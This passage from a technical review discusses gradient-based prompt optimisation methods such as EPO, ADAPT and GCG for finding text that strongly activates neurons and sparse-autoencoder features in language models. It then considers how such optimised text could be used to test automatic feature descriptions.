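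These estimates are often poor. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined them for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Among the shortlisted tokens, those with better gradients were barely more likely to improve the activation, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Repeated searches from the same starting prompt ended at different activations, with a median gap of 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of text.

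Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on one neuron from different random starts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. So if a single search doesn't find a particular input, that is little evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, builds its starting prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, and keeps several groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features.

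### Keeping the text natural

Maximising the activation alone usually produces gibberish. The method of Thompson and colleagues, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), adds a fluency term, which penalises text that a language model finds improbable. It maximises

f(t) − (λ/n) Σ −log pᵢ

where f(t) is the target activation for prompt t, n is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. The average of −log pᵢ is the prompt's cross-entropy. For 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large collection of text, the average cross-entropy is 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1.

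Two prompts that EPO found for a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, show what λ does:

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |

The program selects the strange prompt with the smaller λ and the natural one with the larger λ. The best λ differs between neurons, so EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each selected with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. The user can then choose among the results.

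Fluent prompts may not be easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of them an author, to score prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). Adding a fluency penalty with λ = 1 to GCG did not significantly change the ratings. Without the penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings (correlation 0.645). A fluency term may still be useful if the description is about ordinary text, because a prompt can have an obvious pattern and still be unlike anything people write.

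Optimised text reaches high activation partly because it can be unlike ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues also optimised prompts for random directions in Pythia's activations, and compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO easily reached higher activations when it could produce any text. When its prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average, the search reached slightly higher activations.

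### What optimised text has revealed

The neuron behind the two prompts above responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Optimising prompts with EPO showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to unusual combinations such as "ie for example". These combinations, which a search through existing text would be unlikely to find, suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. But the explanation "detects examples" is accurate only for activations above about 5. Many unrelated prompts produce activations up to that level, so someone who saw only the prompts that activate the neuron most strongly would miss that it is polysemantic.

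Another neuron remained unclear. The prompts that activated it most strongly contained words like "modules", numbered list items and the word "depending", with no obvious connection. The search activated the neuron strongly but didn't produce a description of what it responds to.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied EPO and two new variants of it to 205 SAE features of two language models. EPO-Assist regularly asks GPT-4o, a large language model, for new versions of the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, along with some random ones, and has another model rewrite the rest. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote text based on each feature's automatic description on Neuronpedia, a public website about such features, and on the existing texts that activate the feature most. The table shows how often each kind of text produced the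 higher activation, counting only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

| Text | Beats GPT-4o's text | Beats the strongest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 17.3% |

The upper limit of 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average reported for the Pile, although the two studies used different models and lengths of text. Some of the winning prompts may therefore be much stranger than ordinary writing.

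In one case, the Neuronpedia description was misleading. The feature responded mostly to the number "1", which EPO and its variants found, while GPT-4o followed the description and wrote text that activated the feature less. For another feature, the existing texts that activated it most suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but optimised prompts naming famous people from the past activated it more. These are selected examples, and Graham and colleagues don't report how many of the 205 descriptions were wrong. Low activation for GPT-4o's text doesn't always mean the description is bad, since a text can contain what the description names without being the strongest possible example of it.

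### From explaining a feature to scoring a description

Tests of automatic descriptions usually use existing text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model uses a feature's description to predict how strongly the feature responds to each of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual responses. If two patterns always occur together in the documents, a description that names the wrong one can still score well.

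Other tests use new text written by a language model. *SAEExplainer* (2026) asks a model for varied sentences that should strongly activate a feature if its description is right. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) adds negative, borderline and adversarial cases and measures accuracy for each group. *SAGE* (2025) tests and revises several candidate explanations for each feature, partly because a feature can respond to more than one pattern.

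*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses the same approach to try to refute descriptions. A language model proposes a pattern of wording that a supposed "reasoning" feature might detect, then writes text that has the pattern but contains no reasoning. If the feature responds, the "reasoning" description is doubtful. The model also paraphrases reasoning that activated the feature, which tests whether the response disappears when the wording changes.

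All these tests can expose a wrong description, but none uses gradients to find its text, so they cover only the alternatives that the writing model generates. Optimised text could reveal others. So far, Thompson, Graham, Cardoso and their colleagues have used it to explain features and compare search methods, but not to score the methods that write descriptions. Cardoso and colleagues did the reverse and had raters judge each optimised prompt by how well it matched a description the team had written. They leave a link with automatic scoring to future work.

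A scoring test could borrow the idea of the null patch. The tester would optimise one text for the described feature and three for other features, then show a judge only the description and the four texts and ask which text matches the description. A judge who guessed would be right 25% of the time. Since all four texts come from the same search method, the judge couldn't succeed simply by choosing the strangest one. The tester should aim for activations that ordinary text also reaches, and include moderate ones, because neurons like the "example" neuron behave differently at lower activations.

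This test would still accept a description that is too broad. If a feature responds to "1" and its description is "numbers", the judge will probably pick the right text. The tester should therefore also change the text and measure the effect on the activation. If replacing "1" with "7" sharply reduces the activation, "numbers" is too broad. Thompson and colleagues already make a similar measurement by trying 32 replacement tokens at each position in a prompt and recording the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the smallest drop is large, the activation depends on the exact token.

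Such measurements could also provide ground truth for attribution methods that score tokens, but only for the replacements tested. A null text is also conceivable, since the search can handle several features at once. Cardoso and colleagues optimised prompts for pairs of features, and the prompt for a pair that responded to Marvel films and to magnets contained the words "Stark magnet". A null text would instead have to activate one feature while leaving the other unchanged.

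The main practical obstacle is computing time. ADAPT's searches take about 80 seconds per feature on one graphics processor. A single SAE in that study has about 16,000 features, so one search for each would take about 15 days, and a reliable test would need several searches per feature. Searching existing text takes less computing time at this scale because one pass through the collection covers thousands of features. Optimised text is therefore more practical for checking a sample of descriptions, or the few on which an important conclusion depends.
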